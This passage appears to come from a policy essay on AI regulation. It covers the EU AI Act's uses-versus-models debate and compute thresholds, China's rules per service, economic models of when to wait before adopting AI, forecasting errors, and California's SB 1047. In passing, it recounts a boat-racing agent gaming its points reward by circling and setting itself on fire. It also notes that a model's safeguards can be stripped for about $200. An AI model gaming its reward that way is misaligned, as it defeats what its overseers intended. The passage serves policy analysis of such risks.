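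Here is how ChatGPT would have fared under it:

1. OpenAI offers a model for no listed purpose, so it has no duties as the model's maker.
2. A software firm builds an application-ranking product on the model. The firm becomes the provider and takes on all the duties above, including those for training data it has never seen. The text says only that the original developer should cooperate "as appropriate".
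3. A manager at a small company pastes forty CVs into ChatGPT and asks for the best five. Since she is using a general system for a listed purpose, she counts as a provider too, with duties designed for a manufacturer. She probably doesn't know this, and no regulator is likely to find her.
4. Someone else asks the same model for help breaking into a power company's network. The draft covered AI that helps to run an electricity supply, but it had no category for AI that helps to attack one, because no provider advertises that purpose.

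Steps 2 and 3 put the duties on whoever chose the purpose, but whoever trained the model had the knowledge needed to carry them out. Under Shavell's test of who knows more about the risk, the duties should fall on whoever trained the model. The draft's testing rules didn't help with step 4 either, because tests of a high-risk system did not need to go beyond what its intended purpose required. The application-ranking product could therefore pass without anyone checking whether the underlying model could write malicious code.

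### "Category error", and the opposite advice

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a month later the columnist Ezra Klein criticized the draft in his New York Times column *The Surprising Thing A.I. Engineers Will Tell You if You Let Them* (2023). He accepted rules about uses for narrow systems but called them "a category error" for general ones. GPT-4 could write contracts, plan a political campaign or act as a companion, and the draft contained little about the model itself.

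Klein also doubted that a system would stay within the use its owner assigned to it. He imagined a future assistant, rated low-risk, that is asked for a table at a fully booked restaurant and causes a disruption that makes a third of the diners cancel. He also cited a real case on a smaller scale. OpenAI had trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, with its boat on fire, because this scored more points than racing.

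"Category error" is too strong. When an employer turns people away because of their sex, the harm happens in hiring, whatever software was involved. A rule about hiring can bind the employer and give the applicant a remedy, and a rule about models can't easily do either. Klein's criticism holds for harms that start in the model and that no single user can fix, such as those from an ability to hack or a tendency to pursue goals in destructive ways.

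Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* gives nearly the opposite advice. It says governments should deal with the technology's effects, and compares regulating the technology itself to "regulating the wind". It cites the railways as a precedent, because Americans regulated rates and worker safety but not "tracks and switches". It also cites the telegraph, where they regulated fair access but not the wires.

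Railway history only partly supports this view. In 1893 the US Congress required trains to have air brakes and automatic couplers because railway workers were losing hands and lives joining wagons by hand, and federal standards have covered the track itself since the 1970s. In both cases, lawmakers addressed harmful effects by regulating equipment. Brookings also concedes that its advice would be hard to follow for AI, which touches so many activities that oversight of its effects would have to run through all of government. Earlier technologies also left time to watch their effects (the spindle took almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe), and AI may not.

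### What the legislators added

The EU eventually regulated both uses and models. Six days after ChatGPT's release, the member states agreed a version of the AI Act that would extend some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems once the Commission had worked out how. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for direct duties on the makers of large models. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a deal in December, and the European Union (2024) published the Act on 12 July 2024.

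The Act keeps the list of high-risk uses and adds basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. Each provider must document the model, give the firms that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training material. The duty to inform those firms solves much of the problem in step 2.

Providers of the most capable models have extra duties, because the Act treats these models as posing "systemic risk", meaning harm that could spread across the whole EU market. They must test the models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions and multiplications). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of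 reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this class, for example because of its abilities or its number of users.

When negotiators agreed on these provisions, nobody had traced a large-scale disaster to a general-purpose model. The negotiators relied on tests and extrapolation, and they adopted mostly process rules.

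The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that this kind of law still acts too late. Dangerous abilities may appear only after release, when users give a model new tools or train it further, and removing a model's safeguards can cost as little as $200. Thieves could also take a dangerous model that a laboratory had decided not to release. The Centre wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop and to demand safety guarantees before development starts. Its worries are reasonable, but its remedy, like Musk's proposed pause, lacks a standard for deciding what is safe.

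### Unstable definitions and hidden development

Scherer (2016) had anticipated some of this trouble in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which set out why lawmakers would find AI hard to handle. He began with the difficulty of defining AI, a problem Etzioni later raised too. The leading textbook offered eight definitions. Scherer settled on defining AI as any machine that does tasks that would require intelligence if a human did them, and he described this definition as circular.

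The Commission had promised a "single future-proof definition" of AI, based on software built with a list of techniques. Seven months later, in November 2021, the Council of the European Union rewrote it to keep ordinary software out. Italy complained that the word "software" would miss chips that recognise faces purely in hardware. The final Act dropped the list of techniques. Nobody doubts that GPT-4 is AI, so the definition matters mainly for borderline cases, such as a bank's simple statistical formula for credit scores.

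Scherer's other points were about how people build AI. Development could be discreet, needing little physical infrastructure, and discrete, with people designing the parts separately and without coordination. It could also be diffuse, because contributors may live anywhere, and opaque, because outsiders may be unable to see a dangerous feature. All of this makes ex ante regulation difficult. Ex post regulation is difficult too, because a system that learns after release may act in ways its makers couldn't foresee, and a court may then decide that holding them liable would be unfair. A lawsuit would also come too late if people lost control of a system that can do catastrophic damage.

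A decade later, only part of this analysis still holds. Training a frontier model now takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide and that only a few companies can afford. Scherer anticipated this when he cited the growing role of large corporations as a reason regulation should be possible. Compute thresholds depend entirely on this concentration. But his description still fits what happens after release, when anyone can download and modify an open model, and outsiders still can't tell what a model is able to do by inspecting it.

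His own proposal combined the two kinds of timing. A new agency would certify AI systems, but certification would be voluntary. Makers and operators of certified systems would face limited liability, while those of uncertified systems would have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful.

### How a compute threshold ages

The computation used to train a language model is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of words) it learns from. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^23 operations, a thirtieth of the EU's threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. In 2023, only GPT-4 and perhaps one or two rivals exceeded the threshold. By the middle of 2025, Epoch had counted more than thirty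 models above it, so a rule meant for the most advanced models also covered many that had fallen behind them.

At the same time the line lets more capable models slip underneath. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate holds, a model that needed 10^25 operations in December 2023 would need, t months later,

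10^25 ÷ 2^(t/8).

By August 2026, 32 months after the negotiators set the threshold, this comes to about 6 × 10^23, a sixteenth of it. The estimate is loose, since each halving could plausibly take from 5 to 14 months, but even the slowest rate gives about 2 × 10^24, roughly a fifth of the threshold.

In December 2024, about a year after the deal, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model and reported results comparable to those of leading closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Newer models also do a lot of extra computation while answering a question, which a training total doesn't include.

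The threshold is still defensible. Crossing it mainly obliges a company to test its model and manage the risks it finds, so misclassifying a model does less harm than it would if crossing meant a ban. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new Act, which fits Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026), in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, want humility and continuous learning to guide AI rules, and a revisable presumption is consistent with that. But this benefit depends on the Commission revising the threshold when needed. California's SB 1047 set its threshold ten times higher, so there was little agreement on where the line belonged.

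### Forecasts that missed in both directions

The best evidence on whether regulators could set better thresholds and dates by asking forecasters comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, estimated among other things how well AI would do by mid-2025 on several tests, including MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). In 2025 the institute compared their estimates with what happened.

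| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Actual score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average across the four, the superforecasters gave about a 10% chance to what happened, and the experts about 25%. Both groups expected slower progress. In 2026, the institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

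Forecasters have also overestimated how much AI tools would help. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. Economists had predicted that the tools would cut the time needed by 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%. The programmers instead took 19% longer when they used the tools. The group was small and used tools from early 2025, and METR has since said that newer tools probably save time.

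Experts underestimated how well models would do in examinations and overestimated how much they would help people at work. Regulators would have needed to correct these two errors in opposite directions. If they had relied on such forecasts, they could have passed a law about job losses too early and a law about hacking too late, since one capable system is enough to do harm by hacking.

### Six and a half years for a rule about hiring

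The Commission's draft left two years between the law's entry into force and its main duties. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so a company selling software that ranks job applications originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The Commission's main argument for a delay was that the technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply, weren't ready.

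The new date for the hiring rules is six years and seven months after the draft. Discrimination in hiring is among the most familiar AI harms and the easiest to describe, so ignorance about the future can't explain most of that time. Legislatures and the committees that write standards are slow.

Legislators added the model-based rules last, but these took effect first, applying to new general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, testing models itself, ordering a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

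The Omnibus also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which have already hurt people. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, about four months after the law entered into force, compared with sixteen months for the duties on hiring software, because a ban on one clearly described act doesn't have to wait for a technical standard.

### China's one rule per service

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, instead writes a separate rule for each kind of service after the service has appeared. It regulated recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in an app, then synthetic media such as face-swapped videos, then generative AI, and in 2026 chatbots that act like human companions.

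| Service | An early popular product | Draft rule | In force | From product to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Toutiao news app, August 2012 | August 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 9 years 7 months |
| Synthetic media | Zao face-swap app, August 2019 | January 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 3 years 4 months |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | April 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 8½ months |
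| Human-like companions | Character.AI, September 2022 | December 2025 | 15 July 2026 | 3 years 10 months |

The lags in the last column depend on which product they are counted from. ChatGPT was never officially available in China, and counting instead from Baidu's Ernie Bot, released in March 2023, would cut the lag for generative AI to five months. Counting from Microsoft's 2014 launch of its companion chatbot Xiaoice in China would lengthen the lag for companions to about twelve years. The time from draft to rule is a more reliable measure. It ranges from four months to just under a year, compared with 79 months for the EU's rule on hiring software. An agency that doesn't need a parliament's approval can move quickly, though people who want their rules debated will see that as a drawback.

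Speed also lets the regulator fix mistakes. China's draft rules on generative AI required output to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and contain no false information. In April 2023, Klein thought that China seemed willing to cripple general AI. The final version, issued three months later, kept the political demands but replaced the ban on false information with a requirement to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also excluded systems not offered to the public. The EU softened its demand for error-free data too, but more slowly. The final Act requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible".

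But sorting by service has the same weakness as sorting by use. The regulator issued its synthetic media rule on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, and the rule already covered software that generates text and dialogue. Less than five months later, the regulator was drafting another rule for generative AI. A single chatbot that writes essays, fakes videos and acts as a romantic companion now falls under three sets of rules. The generative AI rule covers services offered to the public, so a model that a company keeps for internal use falls outside it, even if the model could break into a power company's network.

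### What the trial means for Brooks

This history supports Brooks fairly well on drafting. The hiring rule names an act, and its substance changed little when ChatGPT arrived. The "future-proof" definition of AI was dropped before the vote, and the compute threshold, which describes a technology, started to become outdated as soon as the negotiators had agreed on it. The one early attempt at a rule for general-purpose systems, in November 2021, was bad. China's rules, which all apply to existing services, are the closest any large government has come to Brooks's method, and the fastest of them came years before the EU's.

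Brooks's advice about targets worked less well. The 2021 draft regulated what systems may and may not do, much as he recommended. Under it, the company that knew the most about GPT-4 would have had almost no duties, while a manager using it to screen forty CVs would have had dozens. GPT-3 was already on sale when the Commission wrote the draft, so timing doesn't explain this gap. The legislators added rules for models only once such models were in wide use, which meets Brooks's requirement that a regulation apply to something that exists. But the rules go against his advice to leave the underlying technology alone, because legislators had to regulate it to reach the people who could test the models.

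There is also some evidence against his view that early rules are pointless. Negotiators agreed on the chapter about general-purpose models about a year after ChatGPT's release. They could do that because they already had a bill, with definitions they could amend, a regulator they could name and a penalty system they could reuse. If the EU had waited for ChatGPT before drafting anything, it would have had to start from scratch in 2023, and the bill it had already drafted took more than three years to become law.

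## When waiting to learn pays: economic models of 2023 and 2024

In March 2023, while EU legislators were still debating ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter in which it asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't stop. The signatories wanted experts to use the pause to write safety protocols that would make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

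A pause deprives people of a technology's benefits. It can still be worthwhile if something improves in the meantime, most obviously knowledge of the harms. Economists therefore asked how people gain that knowledge. Researchers may learn about the harms over time even if hardly anyone uses the technology. But if the harms become apparent only through use, a pause delays both the harms and the discovery of them.

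### Gans: harms come to light through use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) models a government that decides how widely people use AI in each of two periods. Each unit of use brings a benefit b. With probability μ, AI is harmful, and each unit also causes damage d. Because d is larger than b, the government would want no AI use at all if it knew that AI was harmful.

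The government can learn this only from use. If AI is harmful and a share x of the economy adopts it in the first period, the government notices the harm with probability x. If it notices nothing, it lowers its estimate of the risk to

μ(1 − x) ÷ [μ(1 − x) + (1 − μ)].

Suppose the government initially puts the chance that AI is harmful at 20%, and half the economy adopts AI. A first period without bad news lowers that estimate to 11%. It would lower the estimate to zero if everyone had adopted AI, and leave it at 20% if nobody had.

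Suppose first that people can stop using AI if it turns out badly. A government with no chance to learn would allow AI only if b is greater than μd. With learning, full adoption is worth b − μd now, plus δ(1 − μ)b later, because use continues only if AI proves harmless (δ is the weight on the second period). The total is positive as long as

μ < (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb).

The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff implies a plus sign. With b = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.9, the highest acceptable risk rises from 20% to 32%. If the risk is between those figures, the government expects a loss in the first period but should go ahead anyway because of the information it gains.

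If adoption is irreversible, society still learns from early use but can't undo it if the results are bad. A government that would have adopted AI fully should therefore often adopt slightly less at first. A government that would have refused AI may still want a limited trial, provided it isn't too pessimistic.

### Acemoglu and Lensman: harms come to light with time

Gans was responding to a model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), which was first circulated in 2023. In their model, an economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a "disaster". If that happens, each sector using the technology has some chance of being unable to switch back. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable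 to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

In this model, society learns at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant average rate λ, so as long as none occurs, the estimated probability μ that one is coming falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). Society can therefore learn by waiting, and the best path is to adopt slowly at first and speed up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

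Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example that assumes a 20% chance of disaster, an average of 20 years before it becomes apparent, and a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back to the old technology. Damages range from one to five times what a sector produces with the new technology. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

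Faster technological growth slows adoption in the model for two reasons. First, damage is assumed to grow with the technology's capabilities, so faster progress also means a worse disaster. Second, faster growth puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay gives up comparatively little. This result depends on large damages. Where damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth speeds up adoption.

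The 40-year figure also depends heavily on the assumption that the two technologies start out equally good. After 20 years at the lower growth rate, the new one is only 13% better, so society has given up little by waiting. Under the model's formula, about 3% of sectors use it by then. If it had started out 65% better, 17% of sectors would adopt it on the first day. People who use AI because it already saves them hours of work are closer to that second case.

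Companies adopt too quickly in this model because they ignore part of the damage to everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman consider a sector-by-sector tax on use, and a simpler rule that bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaves the others unrestricted. They see the EU's list of high-risk uses as a similar approach. Neither the rule nor the list covers someone outside the energy sector who uses AI to attack the power grid.

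### The assumption that separates them

Gans also models learning that doesn't depend on use, which he calls "lab learning". The table below applies his assumptions to the same invented numbers as before (b = 1, d = 5, δ = 0.9). The laboratory has an even chance of detecting a harmful technology in the first period. Each entry is the share of the economy that should adopt AI in the first period.

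| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All | All |
| 15% | All | All | 73% | None |
| 22% | None | All | 44% | None |
| 30% | None | All | None | None |
| 40% | None | None | None | None |

Suppose AI carries a 15% risk of harm and adoption is irreversible. Then 73% of the economy should adopt it if the harm can be discovered only through use, but nobody should if a laboratory can discover it. The risk and the damage are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how people learn about the harm. If adoption is reversible, laboratory learning gives no reason to delay, because the government can adopt AI now and stop if the laboratory finds harm.

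Both assumptions are true of some harms. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, but badly where people change their behaviour in response to the product. A test might show that a social media algorithm is harmless over a week but miss its effects on a society over years. Companion chatbots are probably similar. But a laboratory test can reveal a hacking ability before anyone releases the model. A government that relied on use to learn about attacks on a power grid would have to wait until one caused a blackout.

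So the models don't support adopting all AI at the same speed. They suggest testing before release where a test can reveal the harm, and supervised use where it can't. Gans was writing mainly about lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he considered comparable to the harms people expected from the internet. Acemoglu and Lensman say that early use might help people learn, but leave that to future work.

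Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, make a more general case for acting after harm occurs. In their reading, the theoretical literature supports liability much more than early bans. They worry that an early restriction will stop the experiments that would have solved the problem. For example, a limit on model size would backfire if larger models turned out to be easier to control. They would allow restrictions in advance only for "specific, foreseeable, and preventable harms".

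Similarly, Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* finds that liability works better than ex ante restrictions in many scenarios, though the best approach depends on how large the harm is relative to the benefit. The size of the harm matters partly because, as Shavell points out, a company may be unable to pay for all of it. An attack on a national grid is specific and foreseeable, so if it is also preventable, it meets Bryan and Teodoridis's own criteria for acting early.

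### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how irreversibility affects the choice. Using a new AI system now yields a benefit of 10. There is a 0.1 chance that the system is harmful. If it is, it does early damage of 20 and threatens a later loss of 500. Once the early damage appears, the government can step in and prevent some of the later loss, but a share r of it is unavoidable. Restricting the system yields 0. Unrestricted use is then worth

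10 − 0.1 × (20 + 500r).

If the government can prevent the whole later loss, r is 0 and unrestricted use is worth 8, so regulators can wait for demonstrated harm. If half the loss is unavoidable (r = 0.5), unrestricted use is worth −17 and a ban is better. A ban and unrestricted use are equally good at r = 0.16. So even if the government can prevent five-sixths of the later loss, waiting for the early damage is slightly worse than a ban.

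Now add a duty on the developer to report test results and incidents. It costs 1, and because the government sees trouble sooner, it cuts r from 0.5 to 0.1. The value is

10 − 1 − 0.1 × (20 + 500 × 0.1) = 2.

This beats both the ban, at 0, and unrestricted use, at −17. The duty's value comes entirely from letting the government respond faster, since it doesn't make the system less likely to be harmful. If nobody read the reports, or no official had the power to act on them, r would stay at 0.5 and the duty would waste 1.

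*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) finds something similar for companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A company can deploy the technology fully, wait, or pay a limited amount for a pilot. The pilot has value only because it improves the company's options in the later decision.

The example so far leaves out the value of what could be learned during a restriction. Suppose that one period of research would show for certain whether the system is harmful, and that benefits one period later are worth 0.9 times as much. There is a 0.9 chance that the system turns out to be harmless and the government then allows its use, so a temporary restriction is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. That is more than the reporting duty is worth, and slightly more than unrestricted use with a fully preventable loss.

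If the government learns nothing during the restriction, it faces the same choice when the restriction ends. If unrestricted use is worth 8, the restriction has only delayed that benefit. If it is worth −17, the government has to keep renewing the restriction until something else changes, so the pause becomes the start of a ban.

"Waiting" can also mean letting an activity continue rather than pausing it, as when climate policy lets emissions continue while scientists learn more. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that such waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, but that slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action. For AI, the equivalent question is whether evidence arrives before the harm becomes permanent.

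### Models of 2026

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a society that learns both by scaling up a technology, which it can't undo, and by letting time pass. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can grow in each period and adjusts as evidence comes in. A company may go slower than the limit without penalty, and the regulator will still want to enforce the limit later.

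The proof establishes what form the rule should take, but not how high the limit should be or how to measure the "level" of a general-purpose model. The paper also leaves open who should decide. It considers the 2023 pause letter premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. This is evidence for learning by use, but it doesn't settle whether the letter was reasonable when it was written, just as a year without a fire doesn't show that buying insurance was a mistake.

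A pause can also give time to build protection. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), a different economist from Gans, models a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, improving its AI and doing safety research. The regulator wants to cap the monthly chance of catastrophe, and also to limit how late each advance arrives so that a rival doesn't get ahead. Whether it can do both depends on how much protection a month of safety research adds, which nobody has measured.

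His scenario shows how tight this is:

1. Without protection, the final model is about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows.
2. Safety research therefore has to halve the danger about 5.8 times.
3. At the assumed productivity, and with all the computing power devoted to safety, one halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes about 17 months.
4. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the regulator accepts a delay of 12, so there are 30 months in total.
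5. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

In the same scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. A policy that does the safety research first can reduce it to 8%, even if that research is only about 70% as productive as assumed. Under this policy, customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services. These figures rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on measurements.

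In this model, slowing development makes things worse if safety research achieves nothing, because dangerous systems stay in use longer before the final one arrives. This result holds partly because Gan stops counting the danger once the strongest AI arrives. But it is a useful warning to anyone who wants a pause without saying what researchers should do during it.

### Can anyone know the probability?

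All these models need a probability of harm. In the worked example it was simply given as 0.1. Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that for human extinction no such number deserves a government's trust. They consider three ways of defending an estimate:

- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from earlier accidents, but no earlier event resembles extinction by AI closely enough.
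- **Theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.
- **Judgement.** What remains is expert opinion, which varies enormously.

For the last point, they use the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which also asked about extinction. After participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

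A good track record is also weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who is always right and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. The second would greatly exaggerate every one-in-a-million risk, yet under a common scoring rule it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with confidence.

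This is a strong case against quoting "10%" as if someone had measured it, but it doesn't let a government avoid the question of how likely harm is. In the worked example with r = 0.5, unrestricted use beats a ban only if the chance of harm is below 3.7%, so an official's decision to allow it makes sense only if the true figure is lower than that, even if the official never mentions a probability. A reader's comment beneath the essay makes a similar objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, the reader asks, what supports the essay's claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase it?

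Narayanan and Kapoor answer the first point by arguing that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, and that a democratic state shouldn't impose such limits based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a respectable political principle about who should bear the risk of a mistake, but it doesn't establish how large that risk is.

They want policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reporting duty nearly meets both conditions. With the same invented numbers, it is the best of the three options for any probability between 0.5% and about 13%, so someone who puts the probability at 1% and someone who puts it at 10% can support the same law. If the risk is zero, the duty loses 1, unless the reports are useful for something else, such as catching ordinary fraud.

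### Planning for the worst

The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, thinks governments should plan for extreme harms even when they can't predict them. The writer Nassim Taleb uses "black swan" to mean an event with huge effects that is hard to foresee and easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Kolt expects AI to produce such events because its abilities often appear suddenly and surprise its developers. He doesn't expect companies to prevent them, since they race one another and don't pay for harm spread across society. Lawmakers also tend to dismiss risks that look improbable or are hard to quantify.

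Kolt proposes five principles for regulators. They should try to anticipate large-scale harm, use several kinds of rules so that the rules don't all fail together, choose rules that can grow with the technology, keep trying new ones, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits.

The advice to use different kinds of rule is probably the most useful, because it doesn't require guessing which disaster will come. The advice to add extra weight is harder to apply, because the best choice can depend entirely on how much weight a regulator adds. In the worked example, doubling the weight on the later loss lowers the value of the reporting duty from 2 to −3, which makes the ban the better choice. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related objection that if extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else, much as Pascal argued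 that any chance of an eternity in hell was reason enough to believe in God.

Some lawyers think governments already have a duty to act. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the precautionary principle in international law to the threat of human extinction from AI. The principle could in theory require regulation because scientists still disagree about that threat, and the paper criticises opponents who treat the disagreement as a reason to do nothing.

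Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle applies here, because regulation also creates risks. A ban on advanced AI might prevent an attack on the power grid, but it might also delay a medical treatment or stop engineers from using the same AI to find the grid's weaknesses first. If nobody may act without showing that the action is safe, the government may neither impose the ban nor leave AI alone, since both are risky. The principle therefore forbids every option, and people who think it gives clear guidance are usually considering only one of the risks.

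The precautionary principle should be narrower, and Sunstein himself has proposed how. Precaution should apply to harms that are catastrophic or irreversible, and a government should compare the worst outcomes of regulating and of not regulating. Where a harm is irreversible, the government should be willing to give up something to keep its options open, much as an investor pays for the right to decide later. How much it gives up should depend on what those options are worth. This is an economist's version of Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can correct.

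This version no longer forbids everything, because most regulatory mistakes are easier to undo than a catastrophe. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty, for example. But the version doesn't always favour restriction. A pause would also cause an irreversible loss if it handed a permanent lead to a hostile government or deprived the world of a technology that would have stopped a pandemic.

The ability to regulate may be the cheapest option to keep open. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI that could transform society, argues that uncertainty about the technology justifies building that capacity now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about it. In the worked example, that means paying for the people who lower r. A government that has already hired engineers who understand AI models, and given them the legal power to demand information, can act within days of a warning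 and will lose less of the 500 than one that starts hiring after the early damage appears.

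## The dispute over evidence around California's SB 1047, 2024–2025

California's legislators tried to build some of that capacity in 2024. On 29 August they passed Senate Bill 1047, proposed by state senator Scott Wiener, which would have made developers of the largest AI models test them for catastrophic abilities and answer to the state's attorney general. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. By then people were arguing less about the bill than about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI, and they continued to argue about this after the veto.

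Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Meta had just disclosed that training Llama 3.1, one of the largest models of the time, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the legislators were probably targeting models that nobody had released yet. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The $100 million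 floor would have changed only with inflation.

The duties concerned "critical harm", which the legislators defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it recklessly or on purpose;
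- other harms of comparable gravity.

An attack on a power grid fits the second category if the model carries it out or gives precise instructions for it. As of 2024, nobody had caused any of these harms with an AI model.

| When | What the developer had to do | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the model from theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down fully | Mixed |
| Before training | Write, follow and publish a safety protocol, including tests and the conditions for a shutdown | Process |
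| Before release or real use | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and keep records that let others repeat the tests | Process |
| Before release or real use | Take reasonable care to install safeguards | Substantive |
| Before release or real use | Hold the model back if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Substantive |
| Every year | Hire an independent auditor (from 2026), and have a senior officer sign a statement of compliance | Process |
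| Within 72 hours of a safety incident | Report it to the attorney general | Process |
| At all times | Let employees report dangers to the state without retaliation | Process |

Most of these are process rules, but the bill's central provision was the duty to hold back a dangerous model. Unlike China's rule on generative AI, it covered a company's internal use as well as public release. The legislators didn't say how much risk was "unreasonable", so the developer would have decided first, and a court might have disagreed later.

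The attorney general could have sued for damages or a court order, but could have sought a fine only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. The fine was capped at 10% of the model's training cost for a first violation and 30% for a repeated one. For the cheapest covered model, the maximum first fine would have been about $10 million. The bill therefore combined ex ante duties with the largest fines imposed mostly ex post, which is roughly the combination that Shavell's model supports.

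Supporters considered SB 1047 mild. The 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* called it the bare minimum for effective regulation and noted that it contained no licensing regime.

### Lofgren's two objections

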